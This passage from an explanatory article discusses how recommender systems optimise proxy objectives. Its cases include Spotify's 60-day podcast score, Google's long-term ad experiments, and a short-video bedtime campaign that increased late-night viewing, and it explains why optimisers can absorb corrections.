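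None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects, because the change would reach phones and give people a reason to write different posts. Members of the team are now building software that would let users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, choose such feeds.

### Putting survey answers into the score

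Companies can change the objective itself, which an extension can't. For example, they can add predicted survey answers to the ranking score, much as YouTube does with its star ratings. This new proxy can identify videos that people watched and regretted, but it misses anything users don't notice or don't mind.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues showed 1,000 Americans feeds of three posts, chosen by one of five methods. Posts that had won approval from the reader's own political side left people with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other method. People also rated these posts as more insightful, so a platform that ranked posts by such ratings would have favoured the feed that misled its users most.

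The extension experiments suggest that users' reports and stated preferences can also be poor objectives. A ranking tuned to users' reported experience would probably have rejected Add News, even though it had the largest estimated fall in polarisation. In the mental health study, people with the filter were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed, so asking about the feed might not have revealed the harm. On Twitter, re-ranking by stated preference kept the attacks on readers' opponents.

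### Waiting to see whether people come back

Another option is to reward what users do weeks later. Spotify used to rank podcast recommendations by the chance that a listener would try the show. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe the score that replaced it:

score = chance of trying the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days

Suppose 10% of people would try a show with a catchy title, and those who did would listen on 3 days. Another show would attract only 6%, but they would listen on 8 days. The old score ranks the catchy show first, while the new one ranks it second, with 0.30 (10% × 3) against 0.48 (6% × 8).

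The drawback is that measuring a show's performance over 60 days takes 60 days. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model on older shows to forecast the full 60 days from the first few, and it updates the forecast as each day's listening data comes in. In simulations based on Spotify's data, checking only whether people returned the next day was a poor substitute.

In a two-month A/B test, the forecasts increased days of listening per recommendation by 7% overall and by more than 50% for recently released shows. Across all shows, slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a podcast. Both groups in this test had the 60-day objective, so the gains came from learning about shows sooner. In earlier tests at Spotify, the 60-day objective had done better than the old one.

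The new proxy is a listening habit. It penalises shows that people try once and drop, so it defends well against misleading titles. But a habit isn't the same as satisfaction, since people also have habits they would pay to limit. A longer horizon can also reward a system for changing its users' tastes, though here the score credits each show only with later listening to that show.

Google took a similar approach to advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) point out that a short test can miss what happens after users change their behaviour in response to a product. Their summary, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), calls this change "ads blindness" when people become less likely to interact with the advertisements beside their search results, and "sightedness" when they become more likely to.

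An invented example shows how this can reverse a test's result. A results page has two advertisements, each clicked on 3% of views, for a total of 6 clicks per 100 pages. Adding a weaker third advertisement lowers the average click rate to 2.5% but raises the total to 7.5 clicks, so the change looks better in a short test. If people then learn to look at advertisements less and the average rate falls to 1.9%, the total drops to 5.7 clicks, below the original 6.

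According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, Google found that it earned more in the long run by showing fewer advertisements, and halved the number on mobile devices. The new proxy, long-term revenue, reflects users' annoyance to the extent that it changes their clicks. It wouldn't reflect the harm from an advertisement that misled people without their realising it, because they would have no reason to start ignoring advertisements.

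### The bedtime campaign that kept people up

A company can also keep its objective unchanged and try to correct the harm with a separate intervention. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a 2022 experiment in which one of China's largest short-video platforms tried this. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder.

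The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. The first group spent 14.75% more time on the app in those hours and 2.18% more time on it overall, instead of going to bed earlier. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at that time of night. It also did not affect time spent on live streams, which the video ranking doesn't control. These checks make it likely that the reminders caused the increase.

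The researchers think the reminders revealed a taste that the recommender had missed. For example, suppose a video needs an estimated 30% chance of being watched to enter someone's feed. The system has shown this person five celebrity videos and they watched one, so it estimates a 20% chance and stops showing such videos. Even if the person would watch 45% of them, the estimate stays at 20% because the system gets no new data. Then the campaign pushes a celebrity video into the feed and the person watches it. The estimate rises to two in six, or 33%, and celebrity videos now qualify without a bonus.

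The real system is far more complicated, and the researchers inferred this learning from changes in the feeds without observing it. After the campaign, the feeds contained more videos from categories popular with fans of celebrity content, which supports their account. But the share of celebrity videos rose by only about 0.6% of its previous level, compared with 3.9% for games. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so extra late-night viewing may have changed the mix by itself. Some people may simply have got into the habit of staying up. The experiment shows that the campaign failed at its aim, but it doesn't show how much harm the campaign did, because the researchers didn't measure sleep or well-being.

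### Why an optimiser can absorb a correction

The campaign changed what some people saw, but not what the recommender learned to maximise. The system could record that someone had watched a reminder, but its score didn't include whether they then went to sleep, so it treated the reminders like any other videos that held people's attention. People who took the advice left the app and produced no more data that night, while those who ignored it kept watching and produced plenty for the system to learn from.

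Other corrections fail because they remove or demote some posts without changing how posts are scored, so the optimiser promotes whatever scores highest among the rest. A penalty can also be too small to offset a high score, as it was for the highest-scoring harmful posts on Facebook.

Optimisers don't always adapt to a correction, however. In the first toxicity experiment, the platforms kept sending posts of the same average toxicity to people whose extension was hiding the toxic ones. Adapting would have helped there, since hidden posts get no clicks, so the platforms might have stopped sending them. Perhaps six weeks of missing clicks from a few hundred people was too weak a signal.

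The researchers who studied the bedtime campaign suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to learn what else users would watch. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's purpose, because better guesses about people's tastes also make the app harder to put down.

A platform that really wanted people to sleep could instead subtract points for time spent on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. Videos that kept people up would then lower the recommender's score, so its learning would support the campaign's aim instead of undermining it. The penalty for preference changes outside a set of safe shifts works on the same principle. But late-night minutes would be another proxy, and the recommender could raise its score by keeping people watching until just before 1 a.m. It would also serve night-shift workers worse during their free time.
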